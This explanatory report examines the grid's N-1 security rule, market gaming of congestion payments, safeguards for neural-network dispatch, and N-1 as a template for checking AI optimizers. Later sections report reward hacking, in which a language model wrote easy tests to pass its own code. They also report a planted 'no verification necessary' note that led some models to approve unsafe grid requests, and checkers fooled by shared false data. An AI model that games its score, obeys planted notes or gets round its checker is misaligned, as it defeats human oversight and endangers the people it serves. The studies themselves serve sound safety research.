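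Simulations also differ in the basic pattern of blackout sizes. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) reports that some models produce either very small blackouts or very large ones, with few in between. The result depends on how much overload the lines tolerate and on the rule that determines which overloaded lines fail. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) notes that most studies had looked only at blackout sizes, although the drift theory also has implications for the time between blackouts.

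The largest blackouts are too rare for anyone to answer this question from real data soon. Dobson and colleagues acknowledge that the data are limited and that nobody knows how close real grids are to the long-term balance in their model. The drift depends on growing demand, so it should slow or stop where demand is flat.

All of these models are consistent with margins being useful. In the 1,000-component model, lowering the average load from 0.8 to 0.6 makes large cascades extremely rare. The dispute is mainly about whether the load would stay that low. On the present evidence, spare capacity reduces the risk of large blackouts as long as it stays unused. It is plausible but unproven that growth and trade tend to use it up.

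### Getting paid to relieve congestion

Plant owners and traders also optimize, and they can follow a rule while defeating its purpose, as some people fear AI systems will do. A common way to do this is to create congestion and then collect money for relieving it.

Suppose that the north and south of a country form one price zone, where electricity costs €50/MWh. Northern wind farms already fill the line between them up to its N-1 limit. An old plant in the north costs €60/MWh to run, so it should stay off. Its owner instead offers 100 MW at €40 in the day-ahead market, which accepts the offer and pays the zone's price. The schedule now exceeds the line's limit by 100 MW, and the grid operator has to correct it:

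- The old plant has sold 100 MW for 100 × €50 = €5,000 an hour.
- The operator asks northern plants what they would pay to be excused from producing. Wind farms would save no fuel, so they offer nothing. The old plant offers €30/MWh and pays back €3,000.
- To replace the 100 MW, the operator pays a southern plant €5,000.

The old plant keeps €2,000 an hour without burning any fuel. The operator pays out €5,000, receives €3,000 and passes the €2,000 loss on to customers. If the owner had asked for the plant's true cost of €60, the market would have bought from the southern plant, and the operator would have had nothing to correct.

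Economists call this the inc-dec game, because the plant increases its scheduled output and then decreases it. *(Machine) Learning from the COVID-19 Lockdown about Electricity Market Performance* (Graf, Quaglia and Wolak, 2020) explains how a plant on the other side of the bottleneck can play it in reverse. An owner who is confident that the operator will need the plant can ask for a very high price in the day-ahead market. If nobody buys at that price, the operator will have to pay it later, or perhaps more.

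According to *The inc-dec game and how to mitigate it* (Holmberg, 2024), the owner of a small plant can profit in this way even if they can't move prices. Owners with few local competitors can make more by driving the buy-back price down.

### Enron in California

California opened its electricity market in the late 1990s with two large price zones and paid power plants to relieve congestion within each zone. Companies including the energy trader Enron played the inc-dec game. Regulators concluded as early as 1999 that the design was flawed, according to Hertie School's *EU proposal on overloaded power lines would invite gaming*. The state did not replace it with separate prices at each node until 2009.

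Enron also exploited payments for relieving congestion between zones. Memos by its lawyers, which FERC released in 2002, described several schemes by nickname. In "Load Shift," Enron overstated demand in one zone and understated it in another, which made the line between them appear congested. It then collected payments for correcting its own schedules. In "Death Star," it scheduled power in a loop that ran partly outside the California operator's grid. Enron was paid for the part that seemed to relieve a congested line, although it added no power to the grid and took none from it.

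### Evidence from Europe

Italy provides some of the clearest statistical evidence of plant owners gaming redispatch. In *Simplified Electricity Market Models with Significant Intermittent Renewable Capacity* (2020), Graf, Quaglia and Wolak studied hourly offers from gas and other thermal plants in 2017 and 2018. When the chance that the operator would later need more output from a plant rose by 10 percentage points, its owner asked for at least €5/MWh more in the day-ahead market. When the chance of a later reduction rose by as much, the owner asked for about €6/MWh less. Both changes are consistent with gaming. Redispatch cost about 15 percent as much as the energy itself.

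The lockdown in spring 2020 left few conventional plants running, so the operator often had little choice about which to call on. Day-ahead prices fell 45 percent from the same period in earlier years, but redispatch costs rose 73 percent. A model that Graf and colleagues trained on data from 2017 to 2019 predicted a rise of only 26 percent. They attribute the gap mainly to plant owners taking advantage of the unusual conditions, but acknowledge that the grid may also have needed more security measures.

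In Britain, much of the congestion is on the lines from Scotland to England. The energy regulator, Ofgem, estimated in 2011 that inc-dec gaming there had added £19 million to £36 million to redispatch costs, and that the abuse of local market power had added a further £106 million to £115 million.

Germany avoids the simplest form of the game by requiring plants to take part in redispatch and paying them according to their estimated costs. Holmberg cites an estimate that redispatch volume would rise by 300 to 700 percent if Germany let plants set their own prices. CEER, the association of European energy regulators, expects rational companies to exploit such opportunities eventually (*Paper on redispatching*, 2024).

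The extent of gaming across Europe is still uncertain. In *The Cost of Fairness in Electricity Markets*, Linnenbrink (2026) says economists do not yet thoroughly understand the game, and treats rising redispatch costs only as a hint that it matters in practice. Dutch redispatch costs rose from €61 million in 2019 to €132 million in 2025, but new wind and solar plants can raise these costs without any gaming.

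### Higher bills or weaker security?

The inc-dec game works only because operators enforce the limits. If the operator in the example had ignored N-1 and let the extra 100 MW flow south, the old plant would have had to run at a loss. Gaming therefore first raises customers' bills, while the final dispatch can be just as secure as before.

Gaming can still weaken security indirectly. It moves the day-ahead schedule further from what the grid can safely carry, so operators have to make larger corrections in less time. Holmberg warns that a large, unexpected correction could raise the risk of load shedding, but cites no European blackout caused by gaming. Investigators of the European blackouts of 2003, 2006 and 2025 found other causes.

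California is the most serious case. According to the Hertie School, gaming contributed to the crisis of 2000 and 2001, when the state had blackouts. Most of these were rotating outages that operators ordered because supply was short, which makes them failures of adequacy rather than cascades that N-1 should have prevented. Gaming was also only one of several causes of the crisis.

Regulators have responded partly by limiting what plants can earn. In 2012 Britain introduced a license condition that penalizes generators for excessive gains from congestion. In 2023 Ofgem imposed a £24 million penalty on the owner of the South Humber Bank gas plant over its conduct when the grid operator needed the plant to reduce output. Such rules work only if the regulator can tell a reasonable price from an excessive one.

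Italy reduced its need for redispatch. Redispatch costs fell from €1,470 million in 2020 to €63 million in 2022, even though European electricity prices were extreme that year. Holmberg credits new equipment at critical points, line ratings that change with the temperature, better forecasts and revised price zones. Less congestion also gave companies fewer chances to profit from relieving it.

All the competitive U.S. markets have adopted prices that differ by node, largely to stop this kind of gaming. In the example, the northern price would fall close to zero once wind power filled the line, so the old plant could not sell at €40. Nodal prices remove the profit from gaming a limit only if the day-ahead market includes that limit. U.S. markets normally leave out voltage limits at that stage, and Holmberg thinks some plant owners may still be able to exploit them.

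## Can AI-driven dispatch be kept inside the same limits?

A conventional dispatch program stays within the N-1 limits because engineers write them in as conditions that every schedule must satisfy. A neural network has no such conditions. It learns from thousands of solved cases to turn the demand at each node into a plausible schedule of plant outputs, but that schedule may not be secure. Researchers have tried correcting the network's schedules, proving in advance how large its errors can be, and checking each schedule with a conventional program.

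### Why use a neural network at all?

The main attraction of AI-driven dispatch is speed. In *Closing the Loop*, Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022) expected conventional methods to struggle as hundreds or thousands of small devices replace each large power plant. Operators would still have to meet N-1 and several stability limits, and a dispatch problem that included all these devices and limits would soon take too long to solve. A trained neural network needs only a fixed series of simple calculations, however hard the original problem was.

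*AT-SKM-Net* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which a simple neural network produced a schedule for a 300-node grid in 0.08 milliseconds, while a conventional solver took 64 milliseconds. The difference matters little when a new schedule is due every five minutes. It would matter more with thousands of outages to consider, or for a planner who wants to test millions of possible days.

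In the same tests, the simple network's schedules for a 118-node grid came within 1.5 percent of the optimal cost, even with line outages that were not in its training data. But its worst violation of a limit was about 20,000 times larger for those outages than for the ones it had trained on.

In the three-node grid, a schedule can be nearly right on cost and still be insecure. The cheapest secure schedule runs plants A and B at 150 MW each and costs $10,500 an hour. Suppose a neural network returns 152 MW for A and 148 MW for B. That schedule costs $10,440 an hour, about 0.6 percent less, but if line AB fails, the route through C will be 2 MW over its limit.

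More training data helps only up to a point. Stiasny and colleagues calculate that testing every combination of ten values for each of ten inputs would take 10 billion simulations, and a real grid has thousands of inputs. They also point out that a good score on test data doesn't guarantee accuracy in conditions unlike those in the test. Correct answers matter most in unusual conditions, such as when several lines are out at once.

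### Correcting the output

One remedy is to move the network's schedule to the nearest one that satisfies every limit. If the network returns outputs a_1 to a_n, the correction looks for outputs u_1 to u_n that minimize

(u_1 − a_1)² + (u_2 − a_2)² + … + (u_n − a_n)²

subject to the usual dispatch conditions. Suppose the network returns 165 MW for plant A and 139 MW for plant B, 4 MW more than demand. Taking 2 MW off each restores the balance, at 163 and 137 MW. Plant A is still above its N-1 limit of 150 MW, so the correction shifts 13 MW to plant B, and both end at 150.

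The correction makes a schedule safe but does not ensure the lowest cost. If the network had returned 100 MW for A and 200 MW for B, the correction would have left that schedule unchanged, although it costs $1,500 an hour more than necessary.

Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2022), in *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning*, applied this idea to a simulated house with a solar panel, two batteries and a grid connection. Their controller learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) from a score based mainly on cost. The contingency was an hour without the outside grid, when the batteries had to supply whatever the panel could not.

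The safety layer works backward from the end of that hour. It starts with the charge levels allowed in the last minute, finds the levels a minute earlier from which the batteries could reach them, and repeats this 60 times to get the set of levels that are safe now. For example, if the house might need 2 kilowatts more than its panel supplies for the whole hour, the batteries must hold about 2 kilowatt-hours above their minimum. If the controller's next action would take the batteries outside the safe set, the layer replaces it with the closest action that keeps them inside.

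Over 50 simulated days, the controller with the full layer never left the safe set, apart from rounding errors. A second controller lost points for leaving the set but could still leave it, and at its worst it was 0.67 kilowatt-hours short. The first controller's average daily cost was about 7 percent higher. The layer took at most 0.23 seconds per one-minute step.

This is a convincing demonstration on a very small problem. The model has no line limits and ignores losses and voltage, and the guarantee assumes that forecast errors stay within a known range.

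AT-SKM-Net applies a similar correction to whole transmission grids. Its neural network returns a schedule and predicts which limits will be binding. The program first restores the balance between supply and demand at every node. It then checks a small sample of the limits, finds the one the schedule breaks by the most, adjusts the schedule to meet it, and repeats. About 80 percent of each sample comes from the limits that the network predicted would be binding. The rest is chosen at random, so that limits the network missed are still checked eventually.

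Zhang and colleagues trained the network on 70 percent of the possible line outages and also tested it on the other 30 percent:

| Test grid | Conventional solver | AT-SKM-Net | Extra cost with AT-SKM-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 nodes | 14.8 ms | 5.0 ms | 0.008% |
| 118 nodes | 31.6 ms | 8.1 ms | 0.025% |
| 300 nodes | 64.4 ms | 10.6 ms | 0.110% |

None of the corrected schedules broke a limit. The underlying theorem is a little weaker than this record. It guarantees that the schedule's expected distance from the permitted region shrinks with each step, but it does not give the number of steps a particular case will need. A program that caps the number of steps should therefore still check the final schedule.

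The larger gap is between this test and the N-1 rule. The 300-node problem had 960 limits, which is exactly an upper and a lower limit for each of 411 lines and 69 generators:

2 × (411 + 69) = 960

That is enough for only one state of the grid. A single schedule safe against all 322 outages studied would have to meet more than 260,000 line limits. The program therefore seems to have found a separate schedule for each outage, as if the operator already knew which line had failed. In the three-node grid, this would allow plant A 200 MW with AC out and 150 MW with AB out. Under preventive N-1, the operator has to choose 150 MW before knowing which line will fail.

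### Proving the worst case

Verification means working out how badly a neural network could break a limit for any demand within a stated range. Testing examples cannot settle this, because the range contains infinitely many possible demands. But in a common type of network, each unit passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the calculation is linear once the active units, those passing on a number, are known. A network with 1,000 units has up to 2^1000 combinations of active and inactive units, so verification programs calculate bounds on the violation for large groups of combinations and split a group only if its bound is too loose to give an answer.

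The quickest bounds use intervals. Suppose a network calculates

max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

for x between 0 and 2. The first term is between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the result must be between −1 and 2. The true range is only 0 to 1. Interval bounds are always valid but often loose, because they ignore the fact that both terms depend on the same x.

Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, tested a network with 1,000 units that dispatched the 300-node grid. Each load could vary by up to 25 percent in either direction, and they asked whether any combination would push any of 68 generators above its maximum. To check all the generators at once, they added layers that pick out the smallest remaining margin, using the identity

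min(x, y) = x − max(0, x − y)

The program found a violation in about six seconds. It could prove there were none only after every generator's maximum was raised by 20 percent. That proof took 18 seconds, while a leading conventional solver had not finished after an hour. The method worked well, but it showed that the neural network was unsafe. An operator can't raise a real generator's maximum by 20 percent, so the neural network would need retraining with tighter limits and then a new proof.

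This test covered only generator limits with every line in service. To test N-1 security, Chevalier and colleagues used a grid with four nodes and four lines and a neural network with four units. A conventional solver proved that the neural network's schedules were secure for a narrow range of loads. The faster method, stopped after its first step, could confirm this only when they loosened the line limits considerably.

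Researchers have since applied interval bounds to much larger grids, although for a different purpose. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues, 2025) writes the linear security-constrained dispatch problem in the same form as a neural network, then calculates an upper limit on the market surplus that any schedule could achieve after penalties for overloads. The calculation took about 24 seconds per time period on a grid with 8,316 nodes and 6,289 contingencies.

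On grids of up to 617 nodes, where the exact answer could also be found, the average gap for each grid size was below 4 percent, and the largest single gap was about 23 percent. A bound like this shows how much money a schedule could be wasting, which was unknown for the winning schedules in the first Grid Optimization Competition challenge. It can also show that a case has no worthwhile solution. But it doesn't show that any particular schedule is secure, and the test included no trained network whose violations it could bound.

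### Letting a conventional program decide

The simplest arrangement is to treat the neural network's schedule as a suggestion. A contingency program tests it against the full list of outages, and if the schedule fails, the operator uses a conventional one. Nobody has to understand the neural network, and control rooms already have the checking software. Testing one schedule is also much easier than finding the best one. But the operator still needs a conventional schedule ready in time, which removes some of the speed advantage.

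A neural network can also help the conventional solver by predicting which limits will bind. AT-SKM-Net's network identified more than 98 percent of these limits, even for outages not in its training data. If it missed one, the final check would catch the violation and the solver would run again, so the mistake would delay the dispatch without making it less secure.

Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, recommend a similar division of labor for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The model may interpret a request, choose software tools and explain the results. It may report only numbers that a trusted solver produced and a separate check confirmed. If a number fails the check, the system has to say so.

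Rojas and colleagues compared models working alone with models that could use a solver. On a 118-node grid, three recent models working alone misjudged the flow on each line by 54 to 99 MW on average. With a solver, the error was below 0.003 MW. In a car-charging test with a site limit of 50 kW, OpenAI's GPT-4o alone produced schedules with an average peak of 77 kW, while the version with a solver matched the best schedule on all 20 days. Rojas and colleagues note that this accuracy is expected, since the solver does the calculation. The useful finding is that the model passed the request to the solver and reported its answer without mistakes.

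Finding a remedy was harder. An agent, a model that takes a series of actions with tools, tried to repair 39 faulty grid cases, including six contingency cases. It fully repaired 17 and cut the total number of violations from 497 to 237. Its success rate fell from 62 percent on a 14-node grid to 23 percent on a 57-node one. The agent used GPT-4o, which is far behind the best models of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence of what a current agent could do. Each repair counted only if a fresh simulation showed no violations, so the check remains useful with a better model.

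Some tasks, such as wind forecasting, have no solver to provide the answer. Rojas and colleagues could check only basic points about the forecasts, like whether each value was between zero and the turbine's maximum. A day-ahead N-1 study relies on such forecasts, so it can pass every check even if the conditions it assumes turn out to be wrong.

### When the checker has the same wrong data

A separate checker gives less protection than it seems to if it relies on the same data as the agent. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested this on a simulated 123-node local network with 26 solar installations. An agent or any other program could request that some installations be allowed to export more power, which raises the voltage. A checker simulated the change and approved it if the voltage would stay within 5 percent of nominal.

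Suppose false data puts the voltage at 103.5 percent of nominal when it is really 104.5, and the extra power would add 1 point. The agent and the checker both expect 104.5 percent, so they agree that the change is safe. The true result would be 105.5. A reading from an independent meter would expose the problem if the checker applied a simple test:

metered voltage + predicted rise ≤ limit

Xia's own version normally read four customers' meters and then tried out part of the change before approving the rest. The 1,654 test cases were all close to the limit, and in some of them an attacker had falsified the data from the solar installations:

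| Checker | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Same data as the agent | 95% | 3% |
| Same data, limit tightened by 0.5% | 71% | 51% |
| Same data, limit tightened by 1% | 22% | 100% |
| Independent meters and a partial trial | 3% | 22% |

A wider margin was therefore a poor substitute for independent evidence. How the checker used that evidence also mattered. When Xia fed the same four readings into the state estimator, the false data largely outweighed them. With both methods set to reject about the same share of safe requests, the estimator let through 32 percent of unsafe requests, while the direct test let through 8 percent. Attacks designed to defeat the independent checker raised its failure rate to 20 percent.

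Unintentional errors in the records also led to unsafe approvals. When the records put a solar installation on the wrong one of the network's three phases, the ordinary checker approved 42 percent of unsafe requests and the independent one approved 12 percent. The meters helped less in this case because their phase labels came from the same records. Xia also cites an earlier checker that accepted 30 percent of unsafe actions when line ratings were 20 percent too high.

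Three of Anthropic's Claude models did better than the ordinary checker when they had access to the meters. They usually checked the meters without being told to, and none fully approved an unsafe request because of the false data alone. But a planted note saying that no verification was necessary led two of the three to approve a few unsafe requests. In a later test, two of the models could call the independent checker themselves, and they nearly always did. Requiring the call did not reduce violations, because almost all the remaining ones came from the checker's own errors.

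The study covers one simulated network and one family of models, but the principle also applies to conventional control rooms. For example, PJM's comparison of its contingency results with the line owner's is a more useful check when PJM and the owner use different meters and maintain their models separately.

### What the guarantees leave out

All these methods guarantee only that a schedule satisfies the model's limits for the listed failures. If a line's rating is too high, a schedule corrected to sit exactly at the limit leaves the grid just as exposed as a conventional schedule would. A proof for loads within 25 percent of normal does not apply outside that range.

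The transmission studies by Zhang, Chevalier, Tekeler and their colleagues all use the linear model, so even a perfect proof could not have ruled out the overvoltage in Spain and Portugal in 2025 or the loss of the South Australian wind farms in 2016. Learned dispatch has the same gaps as the N-1 check and adds the risk that the neural network is wrong, and the methods in this section address only that added risk.

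### From simulation to the control room

None of these systems controlled a real grid. The household study used measured demand and solar output but simulated the batteries. Rojas and colleagues list real-time control among the unsolved tasks, and say that language-model agents have barely been used in engineering work that requires verified calculations. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy released a testbed for evaluating such agents on critical infrastructure, which Xia cites as part of the recent work on their safety.

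PJM's 2026 operating manual still describes the conventional cycle of measuring, testing and solving. PJM has adopted AI more readily outside the control room. In April 2025 it announced that it would work with Google and Tapestry, another Alphabet venture, on tools for handling applications to connect new power plants. A mistake there can cause delays and waste money, but engineers have months to find it.

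Learned control is more likely to start with small devices, because there are too many for operators to schedule one by one. The University of Oxford's SAGEflex project aims to develop safeguarded AI agents for flexible devices at the edge of the grid, such as car chargers and home batteries. It is part of a program run by ARIA, a British research funding agency.

A guarantee for one home would not be enough for such a system. Suppose 100 homes share a transformer rated at 300 kilowatts, and each home's safety layer allows it to draw up to 5 kilowatts. If electricity becomes cheap at midnight and every battery starts charging, the homes could draw 500 kilowatts together while each stays within its own limit. A project like SAGEflex would have to show that the whole group stays within the shared limit, even when messages arrive late or the network's records are wrong. It would then have to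 show this on a live network.

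## What does the grid's rule offer as a template for bounding AI optimizers?

An N-1 secure dispatch program minimizes cost only among schedules that pass a separate safety check. Some AI safety researchers want to bound far more general systems in a similar way. They would let a powerful AI system search for good plans, but a checker would have to approve each plan before it was carried out. Safety would then depend on the checker and its data, so nobody would have to trust or fully understand the AI system.

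### Guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such designs with three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, and how uncertain those effects are.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification, as judged by the world model. The evidence can be a formal proof or an upper limit on the chance of failure.

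They argue that testing alone can't give this kind of assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Bridge building is their example of what theory can add. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better understanding of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

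The paper's eight worked examples include self-driving cars and DNA order screening, but not power dispatch. Its definitions still fit the N-1 rule well. Dalrymple and colleagues do not make the comparison below, which is inferred from their definitions.

| Guaranteed-safe AI | The grid |
|---|---|
| AI system | Dispatch program |
| World model | Power-flow equations, line data and the current state estimate |
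| Safety specification | Limits on flow, voltage and stability, applied to every outage on the contingency list |
| Verifier | Contingency analysis |
| Backup system | Conventional schedule, protective relays and load shedding |

In the three-node grid, the world model predicts that losing line AB would push all of plant A's output onto AC and CB. The specification allows those lines at most 150 MW. The verifier simulates the outage and rejects any schedule with plant A above 150 MW. The test is the same whether a conventional solver or a neural network proposed the schedule.

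### What the grid's check proves

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part by how much safety they would provide, with specifications running from level 0 to level 7. The grid's limits fit level 3, which covers hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to state formally.

The verifier is harder to place on its scale of 0 to 10, because the level depends on the requirement. If the modeled grid only has to survive each of 5,000 listed outages, simulating all 5,000 settles the question, which is close to a proof (level 9). If the real grid must not black out, the same simulations are just a standard set of tests (level 2). Engineers have good reasons to rely on those tests, but they don't check relay settings that are missing from the model.

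A small chance of error in the model also adds up. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that passes the verifier will meet the specification in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

A new schedule every five minutes makes about 105,000 steps a year. If ε is 1 in 100,000, the guarantee is 99.7 percent for one day but only about 35 percent for a year. The true figure should be much higher, because most modeling errors do no harm. But using the formula requires a trustworthy value for ε, and grid operators have no such number for mistakes they don't know about.

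Grid operators reduce this problem by checking each schedule shortly before using it, rather than trying to prove that the dispatch program will always produce safe ones. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept such checks. They further suggest approving an AI system for only a limited period, since a shorter period leaves less to prove, and then requiring it to pass again or hand over to a safe mode.

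### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA, the British agency that funds Oxford's SAGEflex project, set out to test the approach on real infrastructure. Its *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced £59 million over four years for a "gatekeeper," an AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits. It gave grid balancing as an example and put the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7 billion in 2022/3, so even a small improvement could save a lot.

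*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), written by the program's first director, lists real-time power dispatch among the possible demonstrations. Dispatch is a good fit for the selection criteria. Scientists should already understand the problem, and it should be measurable and reasonably predictable. Existing methods should provide a baseline, and a lack of trust should be holding back automation. Dalrymple hoped that at least one organization would use a safeguarded system in everyday production.

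ARIA has since moved away from that goal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the abilities the program had planned to develop. ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to software tools for modeling and proof. It then canceled its planned second funding call for physical infrastructure and chose cybersecurity as its first application, according to the program's current page, *Safeguarded AI*. Eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million.

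Nora Ammann now directs the program, which is due to finish at the end of 2027. *Safeguarded AI*, her revised thesis of May 2026, still names grid balancing as a domain that could benefit. ARIA made the change because of the pace of AI progress and the faster feedback available in software, so the change is not evidence that verified grid control failed. But it does make it unlikely that a grid will have a verified controller in everyday use before the program ends.

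ARIA's existing application projects were to continue to their planned end. They include SAGEflex, whose leader, Thomas Morstyn, told the University of Oxford (2025) that the lack of rigorous safeguards was "the fundamental gap for industry adoption" of AI in power systems. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* page lists outputs including a method for coordinating many devices within network limits and a study of data centers that help steady the grid's frequency by capping their processors' power use.

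The revised thesis also lowers expectations of what a proof can cover. Ammann writes that it may be impractical to find an exact proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. One alternative is to train a second network to produce a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check.

Suppose a controller has to bring the grid's frequency back to normal, and the certificate is the square of the frequency's deviation from normal. If that square falls by at least 10 percent each second from every permitted state, the deviation must shrink toward zero. The checker only has to confirm the drop over one second, without following every possible future, but it still relies on a model of how the grid responds during that second.

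### The grid as a working example

Dai, Simchi-Levi and two colleagues, all operations researchers, make the most direct comparison between N-1 and AI safety in *Assured Autonomy* (2026; first appeared December 2025). They argue that an AI system needs more explicit constraints as it gains more freedom to act. They discuss supply chains, transport, healthcare and power grids, and consider the grid the sector that already works this way.

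Dai and colleagues distinguish rules about the content or style of an output from rules about what is physically possible. A chatbot's answer may be rude and still usable, but an operator can't safely carry out a dispatch schedule that exceeds a line's capacity. They therefore don't think prompts or training alone can keep an AI system within such limits.

They describe N-1, and its extension to a second loss after operators have adjusted the grid, as planning against an adversary. The operator chooses a schedule, and the adversary then chooses the worst permitted failure. Dai and colleagues would also let the adversary choose how likely each failure is, within a plausible range.

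In the earlier break-even example, the margin was worth its cost when the chance of losing line AB was 1 in 1,000, but not when it was 1 in 10,000. With this addition, an operator whose best estimate is 1 in 10,000 would still keep the margin if the evidence couldn't rule out 1 in 1,000.

Dai and colleagues would use AI for forecasts, explanations and suggested actions, and check every suggestion against the usual security limits. They also propose logging each action that a checker corrects. If corrections become frequent, the system should be limited to a narrower set of actions or need a person's approval. This would suit learned dispatch, where operators could treat a rising number of corrections as a sign that conditions no longer resemble the training data.

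The paper is a conceptual argument with no grid experiment. Its case rests on what the grid's rules require, not on how well operators have followed them. In Ohio in 2003, operators had a suitable rule but didn't know their grid no longer met it. Dai and colleagues allow for failures with a common cause, which plain N-1 mostly ignores, but someone still has to describe those failures before a program can search for the worst one.

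### When an AI system exploits its score

Limits matter more when an optimizer is good at finding gaps in its instructions. Researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking when a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't want. *MONA* (2025) reports experiments on reward hacking that takes several steps. In one, a language model wrote tests for software and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, so a high score no longer meant that the code was good.

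The paper's remedy is to train each step separately. An overseer judges whether the tests look useful, and the model gets no credit for the effect of its tests on its later score. This removes the incentive to prepare a trick in advance, but it depends on the overseer's judgment of each step.

A numerical example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why harder optimization can make a flawed score more dangerous. A model can produce three outputs:

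| Output | Usual frequency | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score is 60 percent true acceptability and 40 percent an irrelevant feature that output 3 has. It ranks the better of the two common outputs higher, so it looks reliable in ordinary use. But a system that maximizes the score always chooses output 3, the worst of the three.

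### Two ways to limit an optimizer

Grid operators remove dangerous options and then optimize fully among the rest. An AI optimizer bounded this way chooses output 1, the best remaining option, if someone has banned output 3, but it chooses output 3 every time if nobody thinks to ban it.

The alternative is to optimize less hard. Satisficing means accepting any option that meets a set standard. With a standard of 0.6, outputs 1 and 3 both qualify, and satisficing doesn't determine which one the system picks. A satisficing agent might also build or hire a full maximizer, since that is an effective way to meet almost any standard.

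Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in 2015, makes the idea more precise. It starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. The system ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, with probability proportional to how common it is in the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the main guarantee, which is that the expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

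The reason is short. If a person would choose action a with probability γ(a), a quantilizer chooses it with probability at most γ(a)/q. So if c(a) is the hidden cost of the action and is never negative,

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × the sum over all actions of γ(a) × c(a)

The three-output example shows how much depends on q. The source considers only the maximizer, and the other rows are calculations from its numbers.

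| Method | Chance of output 3 | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Usual behavior | 2% | 0.74 |
| Quantilize, top half | 4% | 0.88 |
| Quantilize, top tenth | 20% | 0.80 |
| Quantilize, top fiftieth | 100% | 0.40 |
| Maximize the score | 100% | 0.40 |
| Maximize with output 3 banned | 0% | 0.90 |

Banning output 3 gives the best result, but someone must first have identified the problem. A quantilizer can limit a harm that nobody has identified, as long as the harm is rare in the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* states the assumption behind this, which is that designers may forget some possible failures but should remember the mistakes they often make themselves.

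Dispatch is a case where a hard limit works better. Suppose past operators ran plant A at every level from 100 to 150 MW equally often, and line AC again trips at 142.5 MW, below its 150 MW rating.

| Method | Average cost per hour | Share of hours with plant A above 142.5 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Full optimization, 150 MW limit | $10,500 | 100% |
| Quantilize, top tenth | $10,575 | 100% |
| Quantilize, top half | $10,875 | 30% |
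| Full optimization, 135 MW limit | $10,950 | 0% |

The lower limit costs $75 an hour more than the top-half quantilizer and removes the remaining exposure. Engineers know that high flow is the danger here, so they can apply the whole margin to flow. Quantilization would be more useful against an odd schedule that nobody had thought to forbid, such as one that shut down nearly every plant able to control voltage in a region. A designer can also combine the two methods by quantilizing among the schedules that pass the N-1 test.

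Repeated decisions can weaken the guarantee. A control room may produce 288 schedules a day. If the hidden harm depends on the whole sequence, choosing from the top tenth each time raises the bound on harm from 10 times the baseline to 10^288 times, which is too large to be useful. If each choice causes harm independently of the others, the bound on the day's total harm stays at 10 times the baseline. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* makes this kind of independence assumption to extend quantilization to sequences of decisions. The assumption may fail on a grid, as in Spain in 2025, when a series of sensible switching actions together helped raise the voltage.

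Designers also have to choose q and the base distribution, and *MONA* considers both choices difficult. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects quantilizers and satisficers to lose significant performance. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that an agent that can modify itself has no special reason to keep quantilizing. A hard limit avoids this problem only if the agent can't change the checker.

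### Testing the comparison, condition by condition

N-1 works as well as it does because of several features of the grid. The table gives a verdict on whether each would also hold for a narrow AI scheduler, which only proposes plant outputs, and for a general agent that can write code, use websites and deal with people. The verdicts are inferences from the grid's record and the AI research.

| Condition | Narrow AI scheduler | General agent |
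|---|---|---|
| Known physics | Mostly holds | Holds for parts of its work |
| Failures that people can list | Mostly holds | Holds only for specific harms |
| Components that don't plan around the rule | Holds for equipment but not for plant owners | Not a safe assumption |
| Narrow set of outputs | Holds | Fails unless developers restrict it |
| Frequent feedback | Holds for flows but not for rare failures | Depends on the task |
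| Fallback that limits damage | Mostly holds | Often unclear |
| Outside investigators | Holds if they can get the records | Depends on access to the developer's records |

A grid scheduler affects the world mainly through power flows, which follow equations that engineers know well, although relays and control software are harder to model. A general agent also affects the world through people, who are much harder to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling a person as a set of possible behaviors, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the result to be safe for all of them. This avoids claiming to know how likely each behavior is, but it can be very restrictive. If the set includes every way that someone might misuse advice, almost no advice will pass.

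A grid with 5,000 components has 5,000 single failures to check, but an agent that chooses among 50 actions at each of 20 steps has about 10^34 possible sequences, too many to list. Developers can instead list forbidden results, such as deleted backups or unapproved payments. That list is manageable, but the verifier then has to predict which sequences lead to those results.

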